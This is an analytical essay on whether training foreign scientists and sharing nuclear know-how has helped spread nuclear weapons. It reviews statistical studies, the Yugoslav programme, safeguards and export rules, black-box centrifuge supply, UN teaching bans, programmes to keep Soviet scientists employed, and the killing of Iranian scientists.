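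He had worked out the argument in his 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. He argued that cooperation gives a country experts and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a bomb look more feasible and create people with an interest in going further. To test this he used Cox regression to estimate how much factors such as cooperation raised or lowered the chance that a country that had not yet started a weapons programme would start one in a given period. The result held when he used a different set of start dates for the programmes.

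Even if cooperation makes countries much more likely to start a weapons programme, the risk from any one country can still be small. If, for illustration, 15 of 120 countries started a programme over fifty years, the average chance that a country would start one in a given year would be about 1 in 400. If cooperation tripled that chance, it would still be below 1 in 100.

Fuhrmann counts agreements instead of people, so his data do not isolate the effect of training. An agreement to exchange a few scientists can add as much to a country's total as an agreement to supply a reactor. His main result is also harder to interpret because his dissertation found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology, while states that had legally promised not to build them were less likely to. He attributes this to suppliers using nuclear cooperation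 to strengthen allies and help the enemies of their enemies. But a state with dangerous enemies is also more likely to want a bomb. Researchers can adjust for measurable rivalries and alliances, but a government's private intentions are much harder to measure.

Other statistical work has found the opposite. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, describes models by Philipp Bleek in which civilian assistance did not make countries more likely to acquire a bomb. In some of them, countries that received more assistance were significantly less likely to acquire one. Bleek did not believe assistance could have this effect, and suspected he had left out some third factor. The same suspicion should apply to studies that find assistance makes acquiring a bomb more likely.

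In his 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig made a narrower claim. He found that states that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This means help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Soviet aid to China in the 1950s is an example. An ordinary course in reactor engineering would not qualify, so his result bears on training only where the training came with a sensitive plant or a weapon design. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, argued that suppliers often fail to pass on the tacit knowledge that makes technology work. Kroenig agreed that this knowledge was important and said it was another reason to worry about sensitive assistance. That is reasonable, since a supplier who helps build a plant usually has to show people how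 to run it, although Libya left much of the unusually complete package it received from Khan's network in boxes.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, came closer to measuring training. It examines the IAEA's technical cooperation since 1972, which includes equipment as well as fellowships and expert visits. Much of this help is for medicine, farming and water. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. That could be because fuel-cycle skills are useful in a weapons programme, or because governments that want a bomb ask for fuel-cycle projects. India's seven reprocessing fellowships in 1975, for example, came after its first nuclear test.

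Nuclear power programmes employ many trained people, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with such programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did have a weapons programme, those that also had a nuclear power programme were not significantly more likely to succeed. These results do not rule out a moderate effect, because so few countries have tried to build a bomb that a statistical test could easily miss one.

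Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country technically more capable of building weapons, but argues that it also creates political obstacles to doing so. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies watch a power programme closely, so they are more likely to discover secret weapons work alongside it. Sanctions would also cost the country more. He describes the old fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb as partly a self-defeating prophecy, because governments that believed it put these restraints in place.

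This offers only limited reassurance about training. Miller counts a country as having a nuclear energy programme only if it generates electricity in reactors or is building reactors for that purpose. Israel, which had a French-supplied research reactor but no power station, would count as a country without one. The restraints he describes also apply more weakly to a country that has only sent students abroad, because it has few facilities to inspect and sanctions cannot undo what the students learned. Miller points out that intelligence agencies can still watch the scientists, but the Dutch watched Khan and learned little.

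Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke counted trained people more directly. According to Miller, their 2007 study found that states with more "latent capacity" were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and their measure of capacity included nuclear scientists and chemical engineers. The measure also included uranium deposits and did not distinguish people trained abroad from those trained at home.

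| Study | What it counted | How training enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements, 1950–2000 | Mixed with reactors, fuel and other help | More weapons programmes and more bombs |
| Kroenig | Help with weapons, weapons material or sensitive plants | Only where it came with that help | More bombs |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical cooperation since 1972 | Fellowships and experts, mixed with equipment | More weapons programmes where the help concerned the fuel cycle |
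| Jo and Gartzke | Latent nuclear capacity | Scientists and engineers, wherever they trained | More pursuit or acquisition of weapons |
| Miller | Nuclear power programmes | Only through their staff | No significant increase in either |

None of these studies recorded how many people a country sent abroad, what each learned, and how many came home. That would be the obvious way to test the effect of training, but GAO had found in 1979 that the American government did not keep track of its former trainees.

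### How cooperation might weaken a bomb programme

Hymans thinks the negative results may be real. He believes most writers on proliferation assume that the recipient gains whatever the provider gives, and forget that scientists have their own careers. A government needs its best people to spend years on secret and internationally unpopular work. Foreign training can make them less willing to do it and give them the option of working elsewhere.

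He explains this with three terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people in an organisation that is going wrong can put up with it (loyalty), complain (voice) or leave (exit). Foreign contacts make loyalty harder for a scientist. Someone with an international reputation must keep publishing to maintain it, but weapons research is usually secret. Foreign colleagues may also consider the work dishonourable. Programme managers know this and start to distrust their most distinguished scientists. If managers then encourage other staff to inform on these scientists, they damage the trust that a large technical project depends on.

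Training abroad makes it safer for scientists to complain and easier for them to leave. A scientist with friends abroad may feel entitled to criticise the programme, and can hope those friends will protest if the government retaliates. A fellowship also gives a foreign laboratory months to find out how good a scientist is, when it would otherwise have only a CV and a letter from a professor nobody there had heard of. When prominent people leave, others tend to follow, and a small country may have only a handful of people able to lead the work.

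Hymans acknowledges limits to his argument. He expects the effect mainly in developing countries, especially those with badly run nuclear programmes. India and China have enough scientists to lose many and still benefit from those who return or keep in touch. He cites A.Q. Khan as the most spectacular case of someone who left and then returned, but adds that ordinary Dutch security precautions would have stopped Khan early.

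### Yugoslavia

Hymans tested the argument on Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito because it looked like a difficult case for it. The country was politically stable and industrialising quickly, and its government wanted a bomb. The Soviet Union, the United States and several European states all gave it nuclear help at a time when controls were loose. It received three research reactors and training in reprocessing.

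Much of the sensitive training took place in Norway. *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000) reports that several scientists from Vinča, the main Yugoslav nuclear institute, spent years at the Norwegian institute at Kjeller studying how to extract plutonium from spent fuel. A Norwegian firm delivered blueprints for a larger version of the Kjeller plant in 1962. Yugoslavia never built that plant, but by 1966 it had a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility and had separated its first small quantities of plutonium. The scientists had learned a sensitive skill abroad and used it at home, much as Goldschmidt's chemists had done in France.

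Meanwhile, the programme was losing other people. Yugoslavia sent 440 scientists abroad for training in the 1950s, and most of them returned, but Hymans argues that many of the best did not. Dragoljub Jovanović, who had trained at Marie Curie's institute in Paris, fell out with the head of Vinča and advised his strongest students to leave the country while they were young. Several used scholarships to reach North America and stayed. Vladimir Glaser, a theorist who had studied under Werner Heisenberg, took a permanent post at CERN in 1957. One physicist who left Vinča in 1955 had wanted to go home, but noticed that people who returned from abroad seldom got leading jobs.

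The leaders left too. By 1961 six of the seven men who had run the three main institutes in their first decade had resigned, and four had left the country. Stevan Dedijer, a Princeton graduate who had been Vinča's top administrator, lost his post after his brother defended a dissident politician. After he argued in an American journal that science could not flourish without democracy, the authorities took away his passport. Niels Bohr and other foreign scientists tried to help him, and he was allowed to emigrate in 1961 after the Swedish prime minister appealed to Tito. Dragoslav Popović, who had returned from Norway after publishing measurements on uranium-235 that the nuclear powers had kept secret, left for Vienna in 1961 to run the IAEA's safeguards.

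Ivan Supek, the founding director of the institute in Zagreb, stayed and complained. He steered the institute's research towards theoretical physics, hoping to keep his staff out of any weapons project, and opposed the import of Soviet reactors. He also cultivated foreign allies, including the director of CERN, to make it hard for the head of the secret police, who oversaw the nuclear programme, to remove him. He lost the directorship in 1958 but kept a seat on the programme's scientific council until 1962.

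In 1966 the government cut the programme's funding by half, and scientists left in large numbers. French visitors found in 1968 that a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, a few weeks after India's test, he no longer had the people to build one. Ivo Slaus, who attended the meeting as acting director of the Zagreb institute, told Hymans that he thought the order was either megalomania or a diplomatic bluff. Within a month he left for Washington to take a research post he had arranged earlier.

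The details are convincing about individual careers but less so about why Yugoslavia had no bomb. *Tito's Proliferation Puzzle* (Miljković 2021) gives a much more favourable account of the programme's technical progress. Miljković reports that its leaders secretly drew up three plans for a bomb in the late 1950s, and that by the mid-1960s the country had developed the whole fuel cycle, from mining uranium to producing weapons-grade plutonium, though on a small scale. He agrees that the programme had largely collapsed by 1970. But if he is right about the mid-1960s, a decade of emigration had not prevented Yugoslavia from mastering the most sensitive steps.

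Tito's decisions offer another explanation. In 1961 an order, apparently from him, halted discussions about a reactor that would have produced plutonium for bombs. Potter and colleagues are puzzled by his decision to put the weapons effort on hold in the early 1960s. They suggest he may have wanted the money for economic development, felt less threatened by the Soviet Union, or worried about his reputation as a champion of disarmament. Miljković considers security the main reason both that Tito wanted a bomb and that he gave up the effort. Emigration might have made that decision easier, but Tito could have made the same decision if no staff had left.

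The largest wave of departures came after the budget cut and after Yugoslavia had opened its borders around 1965. Many of those scientists would have looked for work abroad whether or not they had held a fellowship. Hymans replies that their contacts helped them find research posts rather than end up driving taxis in Germany. That is probably true, but Yugoslavia's bomb program would have lost them either way.

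Potter and colleagues found that a memorandum of May 1953 listed the production of atomic weapons as the first of two goals for the Yugoslav programme. Dedijer, Pavle Savić and Robert Walen wrote it, and they complained that secrecy was slowing the work. Dedijer by then ran Vinča, Tito had put Savić in charge of it in 1947, and Walen was a Dutch physicist who had worked with Savić in Paris. Few people in the programme had better foreign connections, but these evidently did not make the three men unwilling to work on a bomb in 1953, though Walen left the following year and Dedijer later turned against nuclear weapons in developing countries.

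The revived programme of the 1980s also failed, for several ordinary reasons. According to Potter and colleagues, its deadlines were modest, nobody faced consequences for missing them, and the scientists it recruited were of uneven quality. The uneven quality of the recruits supports Hymans, who claims that the emigration made a weak programme worse and hastened its collapse. He acknowledges that bad management was the main cause of the failure, and he does not claim that Yugoslavia would have built a bomb without foreign help. His claim seems right, although it is difficult to say how much difference the emigration made.

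It is also unclear how far the Yugoslav experience applies elsewhere. Hymans treats India as the exception among developing countries, but Munir Khan and many other foreign-trained scientists came home to Pakistan, a much smaller country, and stayed loyal. A government with a threatening neighbour and good jobs to offer may have less trouble keeping its scientists.

### Too much help, or none

Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* considers whether assistance itself slows a programme. According to Hymans, Montgomery got a negative result similar to Bleek's but was more willing to believe it. His analysis suggests that what a country gains from foreign technology depends on its capacity to absorb it. A poorly organised nuclear agency may learn to operate a foreign-built plant without learning to build another. It may also collect equipment it cannot use. A French visitor to Vinča in 1961 complained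 that the institute took "whatever is the latest thing" without a coherent plan, and that the result was waste.

Selection could also produce this pattern, because struggling countries have more reason to look for help. Libya, for example, bought centrifuges after failing to make them. A statistician comparing Libya with a country that could manage alone might conclude that the help had done harm, when Libya was already struggling before it got help. Foreign aid probably does sometimes distract a programme from learning to do the work itself, but we can't tell how often from the correlation alone.

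Kemp's research on centrifuges suggests that countries may not have needed help at all. If 14 of the 20 countries he studied succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, then training by another country's centrifuge experts cannot have been essential. Stopping that training might only have delayed a determined state until its own engineers worked out how to build the machine.

His evidence is strongest for the basic centrifuge and weaker for the rest of a weapons programme. Building a plant with thousands of centrifuges takes much more than building one that works, and reprocessing and weapon design need other skills. "Without help" also needs qualifying, because engineers who never met a foreign centrifuge expert may still have studied abroad, and from about 1960 they could consult the unclassified report that Zippe had written in Virginia.

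### Would they have built the bomb anyway?

India would probably have succeeded anyway, given the size of its scientific community and the other help it received. South Africa had its own enrichment process, so closing Argonne to its students would more likely have delayed its bomb than prevented it. The answer for Pakistan is less certain. Pakistan could have educated its physicists elsewhere, but without Khan it would have needed another way to get weapons material, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. All three answers are judgements, because GAO found that nobody can accurately measure the contribution of training.

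The studies give some support for distinguishing general education from practice in a sensitive task. Kroenig found an effect for help with sensitive plants and weapons, and Brown and Kaplow found one for fuel-cycle projects. Case histories also support the distinction, since the French and Yugoslav chemists who separated plutonium abroad then did it at home. But governments that wanted a bomb also had the strongest reasons to seek this kind of help, so the statistics may exaggerate its effect. Fuhrmann's broader claim about ordinary training has weaker support, because his data combine it with much else and Bleek's results contradict it.

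A host government would be unwise to rely on the brain drain as protection. Many foreign students do stay, and Hymans reports that 73.5 per cent of people who received American doctorates in 2008 while on temporary visas said they intended to. But about a quarter did not say so, and plans change. Khan's supporters at FDO, for example, had thought he wanted to settle in the Netherlands.

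## What have states done to stop trained people passing on nuclear know-how?

Safeguards, the main international control on nuclear proliferation, barely cover know-how because they track nuclear material. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, for example, has the agency monitor the flow of material with instruments at certain strategic points. Inspectors have gained wider powers since then, but the IAEA (2014) still described checking material accounts as central to its work. Inspectors would have evidence of a problem if several kilograms of plutonium went missing, but a country breaks no rule by adding twenty reprocessing engineers in a year.

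### Why the NPT has no safeguards for expertise

Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids those other states from seeking or receiving help in making them. But Moody (1997) points out in *Safeguarding Nuclear Expertise* that the treaty does not require the IAEA to check whether a state has received such help.

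Moody offers several explanations for the gap. The negotiators could not agree on when the manufacture of a weapon begins, so they left "manufacture" undefined, on the understanding that it did not cover early steps taken for civil purposes. A student learning to separate plutonium can nearly always claim a civil purpose. The United States, which co-chaired the negotiations, was also sharing weapon designs with allies under a 1958 change in its law, so a strict rule on expertise might have been awkward for it.

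The explanation that best fits the rest of the record is the belief that a state cannot have a bomb without fissile material. American officials gave the same reason for thinking the AEC's schools were safe. That belief is true but incomplete, because it leaves out the people who know how to produce the material.

Moody considered several ways to close the gap. An amendment to the treaty would need the approval of a majority of its parties, including all five nuclear powers and every member of the IAEA's board, and would then bind only the states that ratified it. Inspecting research would cost money that the IAEA did not have. He had more hope for regional treaties, and wanted them to copy the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, which bans research on nuclear explosives. The Central Asian treaty of 2006 included such a ban. The Additional Protocol, a stronger safeguards agreement that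 the IAEA introduced in 1997, requires states to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it uses no nuclear material. States must describe the work and say where it takes place, but they don't have to list the people they have sent abroad to learn it.

### Releasing knowledge in stages

The first plan for sharing nuclear knowledge safely predates these treaties. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over uranium supplies, production plants and eventually all work on nuclear explosives. The Authority would need knowledge that only the United States had, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) recommended releasing it in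 stages as the Authority took on each task. Acheson (1946) set out four possible stages in his covering letter.

| Stage | What the United States would disclose | What it would still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations at the United Nations | The theory that delegates needed to judge the plan | Almost all practical know-how |
| Governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science | Production know-how and bomb construction |
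| The Authority is ready to run plants | Production know-how | Bomb construction |
| The Authority is ready to study explosives | Bomb construction | Nothing |

The consultants explained that theory alone could help a rival by ruling out approaches that do not work, settling some features of the design, and allowing the country to start several steps at once instead of waiting for each to finish. Acheson estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years, and little time for a slower one. The consultants thought that no estimate was reliable, and that the saving might be a year or so, or nothing significant.

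They admitted that a state acting in bad faith could use the early disclosures to speed up a weapons programme, and said any scheme of international control would carry this risk. Their main protection was to keep the plants and stockpiles in the United States during the transition, so that the country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed. They also warned that releasing information too cautiously could prevent the Authority from ever getting started.

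Releasing theory first makes sense in hindsight, since the physicists in Livermore's experiment later worked out a design from public sources but never had to build it. But the consultants' schedule covered the release of information, and the Authority would also have had its own laboratories and staff. Once those people had run a plant, they would have kept that experience regardless of the schedule. The United States also lacked full control over what information got out, because Klaus Fuchs had already described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945.

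Staging was never tested. Bernard Baruch presented an amended plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946. According to the US Department of Energy, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

### The IAEA's rule on fellowships

Thirty years later, the IAEA tried to attach conditions to training. GAO found that the agency had awarded 38 of its 65 reprocessing fellowships in 1975. Argentina received 12, second only to India, and neither country had joined the NPT. Italy and West Germany hosted about half the fellows.

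At the end of 1976, IAEA staff began holding back requests for help with sensitive technologies from countries that had not accepted safeguards on the facilities that would benefit. Several of these countries objected that the staff could not do this without the board's approval. The board adopted its own policy in September 1977.

The IAEA's policy, printed in *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979), covers enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production and the handling of plutonium. It requires safeguards only where the agency's help makes a "substantial contribution" to a project, a term it does not define, and it exempts training courses and published information. Fellowships and scientific visits normally need no safeguards either, unless the staff decide that they add up to a substantial contribution, in which case the board considers what to do. These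 terms are considerably weaker than GAO's description of the policy, which was that it limited sensitive fellowships to people whose countries had accepted safeguards on the relevant facilities.

A single engineer could therefore probably spend a year in a reprocessing laboratory without triggering the rule. Even a strict version would have left a large gap, because the safeguards would apply to a facility. The engineer could help one plant under inspection and later move to another that inspectors never saw.

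Later evidence suggests that checking was limited. By the time of GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), the IAEA was awarding about 1,600 fellowships a year, though much of its assistance was for medicine, farming and other work of little use in making a bomb. American officials reviewed 1,565 proposed projects for proliferation risks between 1998 and 2006, but had only the titles for 97 per cent of them. They flagged 43 projects, and the IAEA approved 34 of these. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, but the State Department could document its response to the warnings in only one case. The IAEA also restricted GAO's access to its internal reviews, so GAO could not judge how well they worked.

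The IAEA sometimes refuses requests for assistance. In 2006 it turned down Iran's request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. But it did not make NPT membership a condition of assistance, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, received about $24.6 million between 1997 and 2007. The official in charge of the assistance programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" taking part. This reluctance to exclude anyone fits the agency's purpose, which includes spreading peaceful nuclear technology.

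### American rules on helping and telling foreigners

The United States also controls what its own citizens may teach. The Atomic Energy Act forbids them to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it or a formal cooperation agreement covers it. The detailed rules are in a regulation known as Part 810.

In 1979 these rules allowed companies to train people from outside the Soviet bloc even in enrichment and reprocessing, if the training was limited to published information or to approved conferences and exchanges. Companies had to report most other transfers of technology within 30 days. GAO learned that these reports described the technology only in the broadest terms, and that the government had no way to check who was complying. The rules also did not specify whether they applied to permanent foreign employees. One reactor supplier reported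 its foreign staff, while another did not report two foreigners working on reprocessing.

Between 1970 and 1977, four American suppliers trained more than 1,500 foreigners, including 427 from Taiwan, to run and maintain reactors the suppliers had sold. Over 500 others, mostly from Japan and Western Europe, learned reactor design under licensing agreements, usually by working in an American company's engineering teams for six months to a year. Very little of this training seems to have involved enrichment or reprocessing. The US government did stop some of the most worrying transfers. For example, it refused a company's 1976 request to train South Africans in special enrichment techniques.

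Part 810 is now stricter. Since 2015 it has listed the countries to which Americans may transfer ordinary reactor technology without individual permission. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology need permission for every country. The rule also covers sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. In 2017 a court sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American, to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without authorisation. American prosecutors had never brought such a case, although the law was more than sixty years old.

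A separate set of "deemed export" rules, run mainly by the Commerce Department, also covers sensitive technology outside the nuclear industry. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in an American laboratory counts as exporting it to that person's country, whether through a drawing, a conversation or a look at the equipment. An employer therefore needs a licence to show a foreign employee a drawing if sending it to that employee's country would require one. The rules do not apply to permanent residents of the United States, published information or most basic research that scientists intend to publish, so they affect companies more than universities.

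But universities are only partly exempt. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of breaking similar rules for military technology by letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on data from an air force drone project. The case was unusually clear because his contract restricted foreign access and university officials had warned him.

A deemed export rule probably would not have stopped A.Q. Khan. URENCO already required approval before an outsider could see its secrets, and FDO avoided seeking it by describing his job as harmless. Any licensing system depends on employers to say honestly what a worker will see, and an employer who badly wants to hire someone has a reason to understate it.

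The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, are the closest international equivalent to these rules. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011), the main reform is that suppliers should transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that comply with the NPT and have both full safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force. The group defines technology to include training and working knowledge as well as documents. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides how to apply them.

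### Screening students, and the UN teaching bans

Ordinary students were harder to control than employees. GAO found in 1979 that the US government had no way to notice if a country was sending unusually many students into fields useful for weapons. Officials replied that monitoring unclassified courses might be impractical and might infringe academic freedom and students' privacy.

Moody also cites later GAO reports that the national weapons laboratories were not screening foreign visitors adequately, even as the average number from countries the government considered sensitive rose by 225 per cent between 1986–87 and 1993–96. Countries suspected of wanting a bomb had obtained computer codes and reports on nuclear explosives, sometimes from laboratory staff. Classification rules did not prevent this because the material was unclassified.

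Several governments now screen foreign students and researchers before they arrive. Since 2007 Britain has required postgraduates from many countries to obtain security clearance for certain scientific subjects, and it extended the scheme to visiting researchers in 2021. A 2012 American law denies visas to Iranians who want to study for a career in Iran's nuclear or energy industries. We can't easily tell how well screening works, because nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done. Screening also relies on applicants' plans when they apply, which may change later, as Khan's perhaps did.

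The UN Security Council has asked states to go further with people from two countries. In December 2006, Resolution 1737 called on them to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. Each government was to decide which subjects those were. The Netherlands, which had earlier let Khan in after checking him too loosely, responded in 2008 by barring Iranian nationals from certain master's courses and nuclear sites. Iranian students and academics sued, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a ban based purely on nationality was unlawful discrimination, so the government could not exclude Iranians without checking them individually.

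The UN request to limit the teaching of Iranians lapsed in January 2016 under Iran's nuclear deal with the major powers. Britain, France and Germany triggered its return in September 2025, along with the other UN sanctions on Iran. But Iran, China and Russia, which had trained hundreds of Iranians, rejected the move as invalid, so at the start of 2026 governments disagreed about whether the limit applied.

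The ban on teaching sensitive subjects to North Koreans is much stronger and remains in force. The Council called on states to be vigilant in 2009, and in March 2016 it required them to prevent such teaching in subjects including advanced physics, nuclear engineering and advanced computer simulation. That November it added more branches of engineering and ordered states to suspend most scientific cooperation with people sponsored by the North Korean government.

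These measures came late, since North Korea had already tested four bombs by March 2016 and its nationals had studied abroad since the 1950s. That year a UN panel reported that a space-science centre in India had been teaching North Koreans since the 1990s, including a man who later became a senior official in North Korea's satellite-launch agency. Russia weakened enforcement in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. A few months later Russia signed a treaty with North Korea that promises cooperation in fields including space and peaceful nuclear energy.

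### Compartments and black boxes

A state can also let people work on a technology while keeping part of it from them. General Groves wanted everyone on the Manhattan Project to know only what their own job required. Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax this rule inside Los Alamos, where scientists discussed problems from across the project at a weekly meeting. This probably helped them finish the bomb sooner, but it also meant that Fuchs, a theorist, could describe most of the design. By contrast, the British scientists could not pass on plutonium metallurgy, because none of them had worked on it.

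The centrifuge industry now uses a stricter form of separation, often called "black box" supply, in which a customer receives working machines without learning how to make them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) owns and controls all the secret know-how behind the centrifuges URENCO uses. When the French company Areva wanted centrifuges for its enrichment plant, it bought half of ETC.

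The UK government's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005), a treaty between France and the three URENCO countries, sets out the rights of ETC's owners, Areva and URENCO. ETC must supply them with as many machines as they need, but the four governments must ensure that owning a share of ETC gives nobody access to its classified information. Any transfer of the technology outside their territories requires a unanimous vote. If secrets leak, the government concerned must promptly inform the others and investigate, which the Dutch failed to do after Khan left.

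A plant operator under this arrangement learns to handle uranium gas, watch for faults and keep the cascades running, but not how to make a rotor. That limit matters because centrifuge parts are hard to make. Pakistan found them so difficult that it had to buy many of them in Europe. There is no public evidence that centrifuge designs have leaked through the French plant. But France had enriched uranium for decades and already had nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to steal the designs.

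Russia supplied China with centrifuge plants from the 1990s, and China later began operating centrifuges of its own. Chinese engineers had worked on centrifuges before the Russian machines arrived, and outsiders do not know how much they learned from the Russian designs. A customer with the machines can take one apart to copy it, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks suppliers to insist on conditions that prevent copying.

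A black box also doesn't keep know-how from the people who make it. Some of Khan's colleagues at FDO, for example, had to see the drawings.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) points out that the Cardiff treaty forbids France to use the enrichment technology to make weapon-grade uranium for bombs but puts no such limit on Britain. Britain can therefore ask for help with military enrichment, using know-how it developed jointly with two countries that have promised never to build a bomb.

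### Secrecy duties and travel bans

Once someone has the know-how, a government can forbid them to share it. States with nuclear weapons punish the disclosure of secrets, but many have had no law against helping another country's programme with knowledge that is not secret. William Potter, a specialist in non-proliferation, urged Congress in 1992 to promote laws that would punish citizens for working on foreign nuclear weapons. According to Moody, the United States had long had such laws, but many other countries, including the former Soviet states, had not. In 2004, soon after Khan's network came to light, the Security Council ordered all states to ban help for private groups and smugglers seeking nuclear weapons. The order doesn't clearly cover a scientist who takes a job with a foreign government.

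These laws are hard to enforce against someone who has already left, as the Dutch found when they tried to prosecute Khan. Some states have therefore tried to keep people from leaving. The Soviet Union moved its German specialists to less sensitive work for a time before letting them go home, hoping their knowledge would go out of date. This failed with Zippe, because Western centrifuge research was still years behind what he remembered.

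Russia kept some restrictions after 1991. In late 1992 its security services stopped dozens of missile specialists and their families at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. This is probably the clearest success of any travel ban described here. Moody reports that Russia also monitored the e-mail and telephone calls of people with sensitive knowledge. Yet when people who had been refused permission to emigrate because they knew state secrets appealed, the commission that heard their cases let more than 90 per cent of them go. Officials may have been refusing permission too readily, or the commission may have been too generous.

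### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet collapse, many weapons scientists went months without pay. American intelligence concluded in 1992 that the loss of expertise was a greater danger than the loss of material or technology, and the head of Russian foreign intelligence warned of a "brain drain" in 1993. *The Missing Link* (Zinberg, 1995) gives estimates of 2,000 to 6,000 scientists with nuclear weapons skills, and much higher numbers if engineers who assembled weapons are included. The authorities were tracking only several hundred.

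States mainly responded by giving these scientists other work. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it paid scientists directly for civilian research at their own institutes, so they could earn a living without moving. Tens of thousands of people received money from the centre, which Russia left in 2015. American programmes also tried to bring commercial work to the closed nuclear cities.

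The feared exodus of former Soviet scientists to hostile states did not happen. Carrigan notes that Libya, North Korea and Pakistan did not recruit them in large numbers, although all three had weapons programmes and presumably needed experts. Many scientists did emigrate, but mostly to other countries. Zinberg cites a Russian ministry's estimate that 90,000 left in 1991, about 45 per cent of them for Israel, 38 per cent for Germany and 12 per cent for the United States.

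Totals like these are a poor measure of proliferation, as Zinberg herself argued. If 100,000 people leave and five of them work for Iran or Libya, the danger comes from the five. Moody wrote in 1997 that there was no confirmed case of a Russian weapon designer helping another country, though other staff from the Soviet military industry were working in Iran and Iraq. Vyacheslav Danilenko was probably in Iran by then. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign expert had worked there from about 1996 to 2002, and other accounts identified the expert as Danilenko, who has denied helping with a bomb.

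Surveys suggest the fear was reasonable. Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist, surveyed workers in the closed nuclear cities in 1999 and found that more than 60 per cent earned less than $50 a month. About 14 per cent wanted to work abroad, and 6 per cent said they would go anywhere. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, though saying so in a survey is much easier than moving there.

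Ball and Gerber also found that scientists with Western grants were less likely to consider such a move, and concluded that the programmes worked. This is the best evidence in the programmes' favour, but the scientists who won grants may have been the ablest or the best connected, with better offers from the West and less interest in North Korea to begin with. Carrigan cites official and academic studies that found slow progress in moving the scientists into lasting civilian jobs. In 2007, American auditors reported that in a sample of one programme's projects, more than half of the people paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

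The lack of an exodus does not prove that the programmes to keep scientists in Russia prevented one, because other things could explain why so few went. Most scientists had families and careers in Russia, many had a strong sense of loyalty, and the economy improved after 1999. There may also have been fewer job offers than Western governments imagined, if Carrigan is right that successful nuclear programmes rely on their own citizens. Still, the efforts to keep scientists in Russia probably persuaded some to stay, and they were cheap compared with the harm that a few experts could have done.

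The Western programmes also could not control whom Russian scientists taught in Russia. Zinberg reported in 1995 that 150 Iranians were due to travel there to study nuclear engineering.

### Killing scientists

The most extreme measure has been to kill the people who have the know-how. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranians linked to nuclear research or the nuclear programme, three with bombs and one by shooting. Most outside observers blame Israel, which has not formally admitted responsibility. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush near Tehran in November 2020. In June 2025, Israel openly killed senior nuclear scientists during its air campaign against Iran, at least 14 according to one Israeli ambassador.

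The earlier killings did not visibly slow enrichment, and the number of centrifuges installed in Iran roughly doubled between 2010 and 2013. Fereydoon Abbasi survived a bombing in November 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. He died in the 2025 attacks. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and less cooperation with inspectors. In April 2021, after an explosion at its main enrichment plant, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, closer to weapon-grade than before.

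Even so, the programme might have grown faster without the deaths. They may also have had more effect on weapon design, where fewer people have the relevant experience and outsiders can see much less. Israeli intelligence officials have claimed that frightened scientists asked to move to civilian work, which is plausible, but the officials have an interest in saying so.

The effect of the 2025 killings is even harder to isolate, because Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in the same month. The Israeli ambassador said losing so many experts at once would set Iran back years. Specialists replied that Iran still had its documents and a younger generation of scientists. Some of those scientists had studied under the men who died, and would know at least part of what their teachers knew.

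## How much of frontier AI capability is in people's heads?

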